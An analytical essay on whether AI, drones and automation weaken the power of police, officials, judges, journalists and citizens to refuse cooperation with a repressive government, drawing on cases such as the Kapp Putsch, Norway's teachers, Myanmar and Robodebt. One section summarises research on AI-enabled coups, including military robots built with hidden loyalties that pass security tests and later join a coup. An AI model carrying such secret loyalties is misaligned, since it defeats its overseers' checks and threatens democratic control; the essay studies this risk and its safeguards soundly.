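A government that wants to break up a protest has to do several jobs, and AI is used more in some than in others. In the fullest recent account, *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) reports that China has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, and that joint data systems around Beijing and Shanghai cover more than a fifth of the population. He combines descriptions of current practice with forecasts and imagined scenarios, which should be kept apart. For instance, his own examples show people at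 nearly every stage of law enforcement, although he writes that AI is "increasingly able to run the whole law-enforcement cycle".

The table draws mainly on Weber for China, with the use of force taken from elsewhere.

| Step | What AI, drones or remote operation do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Recognise faces in a crowd and search camera footage for a described person or car | Informers, home visits and checks on known dissidents |
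| Deciding | Recommend where to send patrols and how many officers to send | Setting goals and approving important decisions |
| Giving the order | Pass instructions to connected devices and show commanders where their units are | Someone with authority to order force |
| Moving | Follow protesters from the air and patrol alongside police | Most police movement, and supervision of the machines |
| Using force | Drop tear gas or deliver an explosive under remote control | Choosing the target and operating the device |
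| Detaining | Block a person's train tickets or stop a connected car from starting | Arresting, transporting, guarding and feeding prisoners |
| Supplying | Plan routes and stocks | Repairs, deliveries, charging and replacement parts |

Finding people is the most automated step. The latest Chinese language models can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, anyone in a green hoodie. But Weber agrees with the political scientist Minxin Pei that the Communist Party has depended on millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, and that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door.

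Decisions are moving towards software more slowly. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, with the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan as its first users. People still set the goals and approve the crucial steps. Weber gives a hypothetical example in which an officer tells such a system to make sure a protest doesn't happen again. The system then bars everyone who took part from public transport, messages their friends to warn them off, and assigns hours of political instruction. The example isn't evidence that any Chinese city works this way.

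The physical steps of policing have changed least. Police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot, Bin Xiaoxin, in March 2025 as part of a network of drones, walking robots and driverless cars. Chinese police robots may identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, but they cannot arrest anyone and are not authorised to calm an angry crowd. The police describe them as "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Weber expects robots to make arrests eventually. He also imagines a self-driving car that locks its doors and takes a dissident to the police station, which would automate an arrest without a robot that could overpower anyone.

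Police and soldiers have used force by remote control. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a robot, and in 2018 Israeli forces used drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border. In both cases people operated the machines and could have refused to do so.

Better information has not always led to better decisions, either. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres through the night to Kaifeng. The authorities could watch the rides by drone and camera for weeks, yet they were surprised by how popular the rides became and abruptly shut them down in November. This supports Weber's argument that officials who can see almost everything may still misjudge what they see, though it doesn't show how the police would treat a protest, because the rides were harmless fun.

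### Drones in Ukraine and drones over a crowd

Much of the evidence for autonomous weapons comes from the war in Ukraine, where some attack drones can fly the last stretch to a target by themselves if jamming cuts the operator's signal. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an opinion piece in Georgetown Security Studies Review, concludes from Ukraine's success with drones that autocrats can turn such weapons on their own people. This applies a result from war to domestic repression.

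A drone that struggles at the front could fly freely over a city square, because protesters have no air defences and seldom have jammers. But drones that are good at destroying tanks and killing soldiers would be little help to a ruler in policing a protest. Police usually want the crowd to go home, an organiser in custody and the shops open the next morning, and they may have to find that organiser among thousands of bystanders.

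Automation may therefore replace the people who shoot before it replaces the people who arrest. A ruler whose riot police had stopped obeying might then have few options between conceding, as the authorities did in Leipzig, and ordering machines to carry out a massacre that his police would have refused. The massacre could still backfire by turning civilians, foreign governments and his remaining staff against him, but he would get no warning from the machines that he had gone too far.

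### The argument that a few people could seize power

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed many soldiers and officials to help, or at least to stand aside, and their refusal protected even people who never protested. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI more capable than humans could remove this protection, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take power in an established democracy.

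They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally, and so would no longer need human supporters. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could keep the most advanced systems to themselves and use the systems' superior abilities in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power step by step. The researchers recommend auditing systems for hidden loyalties, giving several parties access to the most capable AI, and buying critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

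All three routes assume AI well beyond what Chinese police were using in 2025. The first also assumes that machines can do soldiers' physical work and will obey the person giving the orders, which AI systems do not always do. If those assumptions hold, the conclusion is hard to avoid, because withdrawing cooperation can achieve little against a plan that needs almost nobody's cooperation.

Seizing a capital takes far fewer people than controlling a country. Kapp's troops took Berlin in 1920, but he still could not govern. The American military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants as a common minimum, which is a million for a country of 50 million people. Leipzig had about 530,000 inhabitants, so Straßenburg's 8,000 personnel amounted to 15 per 1,000, and they could not clear one road on one evening. Crowds can also gather in many towns at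 once, and a force that has to guard all of them will have few people in each.

The ratio comes from armed conflicts with human troops, so it is a poor guide to how many machines would be enough. The ruler's aims for the territory matter more. If he wants people to work, pay taxes and obey regulations, people or machines have to deal with them street by street, and most of that work is still hard to automate. If he lives on the income from a few mines, ports and data centres, he could guard those and neglect the rest. He would also need fewer people to hold the territory if he were willing to kill or drive out large numbers of inhabitants. The claim that holding territory takes many people is therefore sound mainly for a ruler who still needs a functioning society.

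### Fewer operators, farther away

Long before any of this became possible, a ruler could gain a lot by using machines to reduce the number of people he has to trust. Suppose 10,000 people apply to join his security forces, and 3,000 of them would refuse to attack a peaceful crowd. His vetting passes nine in ten of those who would obey and one in ten of those who would refuse. That gives him a force of 6,600, of whom 300 would refuse.

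If he needs 8,000 men on the street, he has to take 1,400 who failed the vetting, and about 18 percent of his force will be unreliable. If 400 operators with machines can do the same work, he can fill every post from those who passed, and the unreliable share falls to about 4.5 percent, or 18 people. He can also pay each operator far more. The operators could work in a guarded building in another city, where they would see the crowd only on a screen and no marcher could talk to them.

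These numbers are invented, but the effect needs only machines that let one person do the work of twenty, not advanced AI. Distance would also weaken the personal contact that Otpor relied on in Serbia. Organisers might not even know who the operators were.

Concentration also creates a risk for the ruler. In a force of 8,000, one man who fires over the crowd's heads changes very little, but each of the 400 operators does the work of twenty men, and some posts may matter much more. Suppose an operation needs the active consent of five people, such as a commander, a network administrator and the staff who release the weapons. If each has a 4.5 percent chance of being unreliable, the chance that at least one is unreliable is 21 percent, rising to about 60 percent with 20 such people.

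Whether one refusal would stop anything depends on how the system works. It would barely delay the ruler if a colleague could take over the controls within a minute, but if the system needs a code that only the operator has, the delay may last the whole evening, which was long enough in Leipzig. A cautious ruler would want spare operators and ways to override each of them. But he might also fear that someone could seize control of the force and use it against him. The usual protection is to require several people to approve an order, which lets any one of them block it.

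## Judges, clerks and civil servants who refuse to cooperate

Judges and civil servants can often block an order by refusing to carry out a step that the procedure requires of them. A payment needs an authorised signature, a prison sentence needs a judge, and a tax demand needs the taxpayer's file. Officials can also work slowly or withhold local knowledge that no procedure covers, such as whether a farmer who has stopped answering letters has left the district.

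An official who refuses openly usually expects to lose their job, but quieter refusals can pass for incompetence. In April 1961, French officers seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Sharp and Jenkins recount in *The Anti-Coup* that orders and files went missing, messages arrived late and civil servants hid documents. Sharp lists "quasi-legal evasions and delays" as a separate entry in his catalogue of methods. The revolt collapsed in four days, partly because of this obstruction and partly because pilots had flown two-thirds of the transport planes out of Algeria.

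### The Kapp Putsch, March 1920

In the early hours of 13 March 1920, a brigade of right-wing volunteers marched on Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Nearly all the generals advised against firing on the brigade, and most of the elected government fled. Arnold Brecht, an official in the Chancellery, put its metal stamps in his overcoat because he remembered how bare the first decrees after the 1918 revolution had looked without a stamp. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966), he recalls that a man came with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, and left with the stamps.

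*Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*, an extract from his 1973 book, reports that Kapp asked the central bank for ten million marks and that its bankers refused to pay without a lawful signature. Every under-secretary had refused to sign the request, and the cashier would not accept Kapp's own signature. Qualified men declined to join his cabinet, and staff at the government grain office threatened to strike. When Kapp's daughter went to the Chancellery that Saturday to draft a manifesto, she found no typist and no typewriter, so the manifesto missed the Sunday papers. The story that typists refused to work for Kapp, famous among organisers, may have started simply because the office was empty.

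The officials acted before the general strike, which began in Berlin on 14 March and spread across the country the next day, with up to 12 million people taking part. The strike cut off the capital's gas, water and electricity and left military units communicating by courier. The officials denied Kapp cash, ministers and any appearance of legality, and the strikers made Berlin impossible to run. Nobody can completely separate the two effects, because junior civil servants also joined the strike.

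Brecht gave equal credit for Kapp's defeat to the workers, the state secretaries and the shallowness of the venture. He was one of the officials, so he may have overstated their part. Many senior officials sympathised with Kapp and waited to see who would win, and those in the eastern provinces went along with him. The strike gave waverers a good reason to keep waiting, since few people will break the rules for a chancellor who may soon be gone. Without it, Kapp might have had weeks to find a compliant under-secretary or send soldiers to the vault. The officials probably could not have beaten him by themselves, but they kept him short of money during the few days he held power.

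They also had a legal basis for refusing that officials often lack, because Kapp was acting against the constitutional president. Brecht contrasts this with the appointments of Papen in 1932 and Hitler in 1933, which the president made himself, so officials loyal to the constitution no longer had a clear ground for refusing.

### The Norwegian teachers, 1942

In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, the fascist who headed Norway's government under German occupation, made membership of a new teachers' union compulsory and put the leader of his party's stormtroopers in charge of it. He also enrolled everyone aged 10 to 18 in a youth movement, and teachers expected that they would have to help indoctrinate its members. Sharp's *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them* describes how Haakon Holmboe, a teacher in the town of Hamar, was at the railway station when a friend handed him a matchbox with a short statement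 of refusal inside. Each teacher was to copy out the statement, sign it and post it to the education department on 20 February.

Between 8,000 and 10,000 of Norway's 12,000 teachers did so. Holmboe said that even 4,000 or 5,000 would have been a success. The government closed the schools for a month, blaming a fuel shortage even though Norway had extensive forests, and threatened the teachers' jobs, pay and pensions. Most teachers had already been paying 2 percent of their income into a resistance fund. The closure also irritated parents, who now had their children at home, and 200,000 of them wrote letters of protest, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories.

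Police then arrested about 1,000 teachers. Only 32 of them retracted, the Future of Freedom Foundation reports, and the government shipped 499 to a labour camp near Kirkenes in the Arctic. By mid-May the government had given up on the fascist union, and by 4 November the surviving prisoners had come home. Quisling eventually dropped his wider plan for a corporate state, in which similar bodies would have controlled every occupation.

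The teachers were willing to teach, and some held classes in private while the schools were shut. They refused one part of the job, and Quisling had far too few loyal teachers to get it done without them. Sharp notes, however, that the German occupiers had no difficulty finding labourers, even to build military installations, and they stayed until 1945.

This is conjecture, but if software had been giving the lessons, Quisling's ministry could have changed the curriculum in every classroom at once, and no teacher's letter would have stopped it. Parents could still have sent their 200,000 letters and kept their children at home.

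### Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement

Myanmar's officials have had to hold out for much longer. After the army seized power on 1 February 2021, health workers walked out, and other state employees joined them in what became the Civil Disobedience Movement. Within a month, public hospitals were empty, government offices were dark and trains weren't leaving the stations, according to The Vibes' *Myanmar's civil servant strikes start to bite* (2021).

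Most figures for the strike come from its supporters. According to DVB (2026), a Burmese news outlet, the National Unity Government, a parallel government opposed to the army, says 295,802 civil servants joined and over 110,000 were still taking part in June 2025. That would be about 37 percent after four years. But Radio Free Asia's *Anti-junta teachers still 130,000-strong* gives more than 200,000 teachers at the start, and Burma News International's *Regime threatens CDM health workers, demanding they return to work* gives more than 100,000 health workers. Those two groups alone would exceed the National Unity Government's total, so at least one number is too high or the sources count different people.

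Participation also varied widely. Dawn's *125,000 Myanmar teachers suspended for opposing coup* (2021) reports that 125,900 of about 430,000 teachers, or 29 percent, were suspended. In The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar Construction Ministry Sacks 181 Striking Staff*, a dismissed engineer says fewer than 10 percent of staff at the ministry's headquarters had joined the strike, and many strikers in the ministry had gone back to work.

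The junta punished civil servants who went on strike. One university had to send the education ministry a daily list of strikers, according to Burma News International's *Dozens of Sittwe University staff dismissed for joining CDM*. Health workers report that the nursing council confiscated strikers' licences and that nursing students took over the jobs of dismissed staff. Frontier Myanmar's *Striking civil servants still face regime's wrath, 18 months on* describes how blacklists kept strikers from finding other work or travelling, and how many were desperately short of money. Supporters raised hundreds of thousands of dollars, but even $900,000 would be only about $3 for each of the 295,802 strikers. A monitoring group cited by DVB counts at least 66 strikers killed and 354 arrested.

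Five years after the coup, Myanmar's junta asked striking civil servants to come back and promised to take absent employees off its blacklists (Arab News, *Myanmar junta calls coup-protesting civil servants back to work*, 2026). It may still have been short of staff, or it may have wanted to look like a normal government after its recent elections. DVB reports that some people who tried to return were arrested, one after asking the police for the recommendation letter he needed.

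The strike severely damaged public services but did not remove the generals, who could keep fighting with schools half empty. In the earlier model of refusal, the generals could tolerate a very large loss from teachers and nurses, but not from soldiers. Kapp could tolerate hardly any loss because he needed money within days. Software would have helped the generals most with the strikers' clerical work and least in the hospitals.

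### Where software decides and where people sign

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) lists benefits, immigration claims, criminal risk and housing among the areas where algorithms now perform public functions. An official's ability to refuse depends on whether the software recommends a decision or makes it, and governments differ on this even for similar work.

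| Institution | What the software does | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Supreme Federal Court | Drafts case summaries and reports, since December 2024 | Judges and their staff |
| Courts in Shenzhen, China | Helps to manage cases and drafts judgments, since 2024 | The judge, who stays responsible under national rules |
| Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, in six states | Screens requests for certain treatments, since January 2026 | A clinician, before any refusal |
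| American Arbitration Association, a private body | Drafts decisions in construction disputes argued only on paper, since November 2025 | A human arbitrator |
| German tax offices | Assess straightforward income tax returns from start to finish | Nobody, unless something in the return calls for a check |

German law allows a fully automated decision only where a statute provides for it and an official would have no discretion. A taxpayer can also bring in an official by writing an explanation in a free-text box. The cases that can be fully automated are therefore those in which an official's refusal to cooperate would be hardest to justify. The other four institutions kept a human approver, at least formally, for decisions that require judgment.

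### Robodebt

In its Robodebt scheme, Australia's government automated a decision that needed judgment, without using advanced AI. From 2016 the welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year. If they had reported less while on benefits, the system calculated a debt, which they had to disprove.

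Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. On the agency's reckoning, the student has hidden A$13,000. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the student receives a demand for A$6,500 and owes nothing. (The real benefit rules were more complicated.)

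Before the change, staff usually investigated such discrepancies themselves, sometimes by asking employers for pay records. They handled about 20,000 a year, while the new system could send that many notices in a week.

Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the legislation. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. Appealing would have risked a binding ruling. The government didn't appeal, and kept using the method against everyone else. Carney's appointment ended that year, and the government did not renew it.

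A legal aid office finally stopped the scheme by bringing a case for Deanna Amato. The government had taken her tax refund of about A$1,700 towards an alleged debt. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared the debt invalid. The next year ministers promised to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Refusing to pay would not have protected Amato, because the government could keep her refund. She needed a lawyer and a court that ministers would obey, and people opposing an autocrat may not have either.

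### What becomes of the quiet refusal

Robodebt supports the claim that automation removes the small refusals officials once made. Previously, an officer who doubted a debt could telephone an employer or put the file at the bottom of the pile, but the automated system sent the notice regardless.

Suppose 500 officers handle 40 unjust cases each, and one officer in ten quietly drops all of theirs. Of the 20,000 people affected, 2,000 escape. Now suppose a single administrator runs all the cases through software, with the same one-in-ten chance of refusing. If a refusal stands, the average number who escape is still 2,000, but nine times out of ten nobody does. When the administrator does refuse, the minister sees that no notices have gone out and finds a replacement.

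Quiet refusal does not always protect people. Registrars in the American South used delay and technicalities to keep Black citizens off the electoral roll, and an automatic system with fair rules would have taken that power away from them. Quiet refusal can also survive when a computer makes the final decision. If software depends on a village clerk to record who lives in each house, the clerk can still falsely record that a wanted man has moved away. The claim that automation ends quiet refusal holds best for decisions made from data the government already has, as in Robodebt.

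Automation also concentrates control in the people who can change the rules, grant access to the records or switch the system off, and they might use that control to refuse. Just Security's *When Loyalties Shift* notes that staff of the US Social Security Administration resigned rather than give sensitive records to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The agency's acting head, Michelle King, left in February 2025 after a dispute over access, and the White House replaced her with Leland Dudek, an employee who had been helping the team. A court temporarily blocked the access, but in June the Supreme Court allowed it while the case continued.

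The resignations drew attention to the dispute, but an official who leaves a controlling post also opens it to someone more obliging. Just Security distinguishes between breaking with an institution and staying inside to organise colleagues quietly. The case for staying is stronger where only a few people hold the controls than it was in Kapp's Berlin. Kapp could not easily replace Brecht's stamps, but a head of security can cancel a departing administrator's password in seconds and issue a new one.

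The people who run a government's AI may not work for the state. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, quotes a Palantir executive saying in 2021 that the software company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". Veitch argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond what law can restrain, because its decisions do not fit legal categories such as intention and responsibility. But in the Robodebt case, which involved a far simpler system, the court had to decide only whether the government had a lawful basis for the debt, not what the software had intended. A judge could ask the same question about a decision by the most advanced AI, though the ruling would have effect only if the government accepted it.

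### When a signature is a real choice

Many proposals for automated government require a person to approve important decisions. That person first needs enough time to review them. Ten officials checking 20,000 Robodebt notices in a 40-hour week would have 72 seconds for each.

Approvers also need some confidence that they are allowed to disagree. From 2014 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could overrule it but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Staff may have sincerely agreed with the software in some cases, but they were also short of time, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors.

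Even independent judges don't always check their staff's work carefully. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew error-filled orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Federal judges have their jobs for life, so nobody could have punished these two for rejecting the drafts, but they had failed to catch the mistakes.

European judges have sometimes looked at whether the person who formally approves a decision actually makes it. EU data protection law restricts decisions made by software alone if they significantly affect people. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The restriction can therefore apply even when a bank employee gives the final approval, if that employee routinely follows the score.

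The effect of a walkout also depends on what happens when nobody signs. In 1920 a request for money needed an official's signature, so Kapp got nothing from officials who refused, hid or stayed at home. An automated system could instead make each payment unless an official objected within a day. Officials would have the same legal power to stop a payment, but if they all walked out, every payment would go through. Organisers who want to know where officials can refuse in an automated office therefore need to know what the system does when the approver is absent.

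A ruler may also abolish the requirement. In late 1940 the German commissioner in Norway told the country's Supreme Court that it could not review his decrees. The judges resigned together, and he appointed others. Mei and Broyde propose constitutional protection for refusal, which would let bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils reject algorithmic tools and let individuals refuse systems that violate their conscience. Such protection could help in a democracy whose government still obeys its courts, but would have been little use in occupied Norway.

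### Lawyers and litigants who stay away

Lawyers can refuse to cooperate with a court even when its judges comply. In November 2007 Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's military ruler, suspended the constitution and demanded a new oath from senior judges. About sixty refused to take it or were not invited to, and lawyers boycotted the judges who replaced them. Despite the boycott, the new judges quickly gave Musharraf the ruling he needed for a second term as president. But the lawyers kept protesting after he left office, and in March 2009 his elected successors reinstated the chief justice he had removed.

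An automated court could also keep issuing rulings during a lawyers' boycott, perhaps faster than before, but it would lose the information lawyers bring. Robodebt's method failed once lawyers could test it in court, and a court that heard only from the government would have had no reason to question the use of average income. A ruler who wants accurate decisions should regard that as a serious loss, though one who wants convictions may not. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* describes how Myanmar's junta obstructs lawyers and tries political cases in closed courts inside prisons, neither of which required AI.

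Defendants can also put pressure on a human court by insisting on every procedure the law allows them. In the United States, roughly 95 percent of felony convictions come from guilty pleas. If 5 percent of defendants now go to trial, another 5 percent demanding one would double the number of trials, and the courts don't have enough judges or courtrooms for that. Software that could hear any number of cases at once would remove most of that pressure, unless the law still required a human judge or jury.

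People can boycott a government's courts by taking their disputes elsewhere. In 1920 Irish republicans set up their own courts, and neighbours took their land disputes to them. When British judges arrived in many counties that summer, few jurors or litigants turned up. Automation would have removed the need for jurors, but it would not have brought back the litigants. This kind of boycott works only while people have another court they trust and the losing side accepts its judgment. In a criminal case, or when the government is collecting a debt, a defendant who stays away usually loses by default.

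## Media, surveillance and whether a campaign can form

Strikes, boycotts and marches succeed only if many people join at about the same time, and most people join only if they expect others to. A government that most citizens detest can therefore survive as long as they don't know how many others feel the same way. The media can keep them from finding out, and surveillance can help the police stop the few who might tell them. Media and surveillance have always needed staff who could refuse to cooperate, and AI could reduce the number needed.

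### Why people who agree stay silent

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for people publicly expressing opinions they do not hold, to avoid the consequences of being honest. Each person who does this makes the government look more popular, which gives others a reason to keep quiet too.

In 1991 Kuran illustrated the idea with ten people, each of whom will openly oppose the government once a certain share of the group already does. One person needs 0 percent, two need 20, and the others need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. At first, only the person who needs 0 percent protests. Then one of the two who needed 20 percent has a bad experience at a government office and becomes willing to join at 10. She joins, which brings the total to 20 percent, enough for the other person who needed 20. Each new protester then brings in the next, until nine of the ten openly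 oppose the government. Nobody could have predicted this from public behaviour, because people's thresholds are private.

The example assumes that everyone can see how much opposition there is. If the media hid half of it, the woman with the new grievance would see 5 percent opposition instead of 10 and stay silent. If journalists then stopped hiding it, nine people would end up protesting, without any further change in anyone's opinion of the government.

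### When media staff refuse

Hiding opposition used to take many editors, presenters and technicians. When they refused, the public learned about the opposition and saw that people inside the system had stopped believing in it.

In November 2004, Ukraine's state television channel reported that the government's candidate had won the presidential election. Natalia Dmytruk, who interpreted the news for deaf viewers, ignored the script and signed that the results were lies. Journalists at her channel and at private ones were already rebelling against secret instructions from the president's office, and within days the main channels had promised balanced news. The movement had already begun, with huge crowds in central Kyiv since the day after the vote, but the journalists showed viewers elsewhere how large it was. In December the Supreme Court ordered a new vote, which the opposition won.

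The same kind of refusal achieved less in Belarus. Many employees of the state broadcaster resigned or went on strike after the disputed election of August 2020. President Alexander Lukashenko said he had asked Russia for journalists, and Russians took over some of the work. He was able to replace much of the lost work within days, without AI, and the channels stayed on air. His security forces also remained loyal, and he stayed in power.

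AI could make such replacements easier. Xinhua, China's state news agency, introduced a computer-generated newsreader in 2018, and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites research suggesting that Venezuela may use synthetic newscasters for disinformation. A synthetic presenter would not depart from the script out of shame, as Dmytruk did. The same paper describes Russia's Oculus project, which automatically detects and suppresses banned text online and monitors the people who share it.

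Software that ranks posts may be harder to resist than software that deletes them. When an editor drops a story, the editor and a few colleagues know about it, and any of them could leak it. If a ranking system shows a post to 200 people instead of 200,000, its author may conclude that nobody cares. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how, since March 2022, China has required platforms whose recommendations could affect public opinion or "social mobilization" to file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator.

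People still decide what such systems promote and suppress, and one of those people could publish the instructions. But a small team that sets rules for software can't disrupt the news by walking out as much as a whole newsroom could. AI also makes it easier to fake footage of a crowd, and easier for a government to dismiss real footage as fake. If people stop trusting what they see on screens, a large protest may convince mainly the people who attend it, though this is conjecture.

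### Does AI surveillance reduce protest?

The most careful evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats. They then searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by local police and other security agencies.

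Police buy this AI in response to unrest, so comparing cities that had more of it with cities that had less would be misleading. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Cities with more unrest therefore tend to have more of the AI, even if it reduces unrest.

The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot control. An algorithm chose the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted local unrest, accounting for unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The researchers then tested whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI.

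Where police had an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. For purchases of AI and high-resolution cameras combined, the increase was 0.91 at the average level and 0.34 at one standard deviation above it. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did facial-recognition AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run cities buying more technology.

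The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half, although some versions with more controls give a clearer result. Police AI was also not distributed at random, so some other change in the cities that bought it may explain the decline. The data would show the same decline if the police had become better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and that the study found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

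Their finding also covers only the additional unrest that comes with favourable weather, so it does not show that AI cuts all protest by a quarter. People who protest only when the weather suits them are probably not the most determined. The average prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, had 0.6 recorded protests every three months, and most were probably far smaller than a campaign to remove a government. Beraja and colleagues caution that they are not claiming China's stability rests mainly on AI.

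*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a later conference paper from August 2026, supports the distinction between cameras and the software that identifies people. It located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared them with 136,330 protests in China. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone were associated with fewer protests only within about 200 metres, and some protests appeared to have moved a few streets away. The paper argues that facial recognition has a wider effect because it lets the police reach organisers before a protest grows. The evidence is still correlational, and the study has no equivalent of the weather test.

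*Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) found that having more neighbourhood agents in China made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, while having more cameras did not. The agents visit residents, listen to complaints, and offer promises or warnings. Many start each month with ten points and lose between two and five, along with some pay, if they fail to settle complaints and prevent collective action. Because they live among the people they watch, they could stall or look away, like members of any other pillar of support.

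### The calibration dilemma

Preference falsification hides people's opinions from a ruler as well as from one another, and surveillance might help him uncover them. Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt* (2020) that digital surveillance lets a dictator identify his real opponents and repress them individually instead of spending money to keep everyone content.

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that surveillance can do this reliably. A system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off above which the police act. If the cut-off is low, the police will harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, they will miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that it persists however good the AI becomes.

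They imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Only about one in every thousand people it flags will be a threat. They write that no amount of processing power can change this, because real threats are so rare.

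Processing power cannot change how rare threats are, but better AI might lower the false alarm rate. The table assumes the system still catches 99 percent of threats.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are real threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

In a city of a million, a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would leave only about 110 people flagged, though most of them would still be innocent. The police could investigate them all within days. If they began by discreetly checking records, most of the innocent would never know and would have no new grievance.

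The ruler might not need a better system. Suppose the scores of innocent people and of real threats each follow a bell curve of the same width, and the system is as accurate as in the original example. The ruler could then raise the cut-off until the system flags only 100 innocent people and still catch about eight of the ten threats. But a weaker system, which caught five of the ten at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, would probably catch at most one after the same change. The dilemma is therefore serious for poor predictors and mild for very good ones.

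Nobody has shown that a system can predict who will become an organiser with close to 99 percent accuracy. Some people who will lead a protest next month have not yet decided to attend one. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes an algorithm in a Chinese patent that classifies people as high risk if they have lacked steady work for over a year, or have reportedly not left home for a week. This rule would flag many people who were only unemployed or ill, though it isn't clear whether anyone will use it.

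Identifying someone who has already acted is much easier than predicting who will act. Moscow's metro surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but by then Russia had stopped recognising the court's authority.

### Health codes and street cameras

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the health code that China used during the covid pandemic. A phone app showed green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine its holder to home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no practical way to appeal. In 2022, officials reportedly turned codes red for customers of several rural banks in Henan province who wanted to travel to protest about their frozen savings.

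That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for censors to delete. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its restrictions, while the police pursued some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten control until it provokes a backlash, then abruptly loosen it.

The case shows that people resent automated control, but it is weaker evidence about errors of prediction. In Henan, officials knew exactly whose travel they wanted to stop and misused a disease-control system to do it. In November, people were angry mainly about the lockdowns, which a perfectly accurate health code would still have enforced. Weber notes that the largest protests were in Shanghai, after a fire more than 3,000 kilometres away killed ten people. Protesters believed the lockdown had hindered the victims'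 escape.

Iran's street cameras, which the government installed after the 2022 protests to detect women without the compulsory headscarf, had almost the opposite problem. Suppose 300,000 out of a million women go without one, and the cameras are 99 percent accurate. They will correctly flag 297,000 women and wrongly flag 7,000, so about 98 percent of the alarms will be right. The government must then deal with 297,000 women who have broken the law. Women's continued defiance suggests that the state could detect more disobedience than it could punish.

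The police also don't need to search a population to find a mass protest, because everyone knows where it is once 50,000 people are in a square. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes a system that raises an alarm as soon as a protest starts, rather than predicting it. The system might get officers to a single protester within minutes, but they would learn nothing useful from it about crowds that already filled the streets, as in Iran in January 2026.

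AI surveillance is most dangerous to a campaign in its early stages, when the police may need to find only ten organisers. Later, it could discourage people from marching again if the police can identify marchers and punish them one at a time after the crowd has gone home.

### What better AI might not fix

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that people adapt once they know what the police are looking for, a problem that does not depend on the number of false alarms. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and others invent code words or leave their phones at home. A system trained on older behaviour can then miss current organisers.

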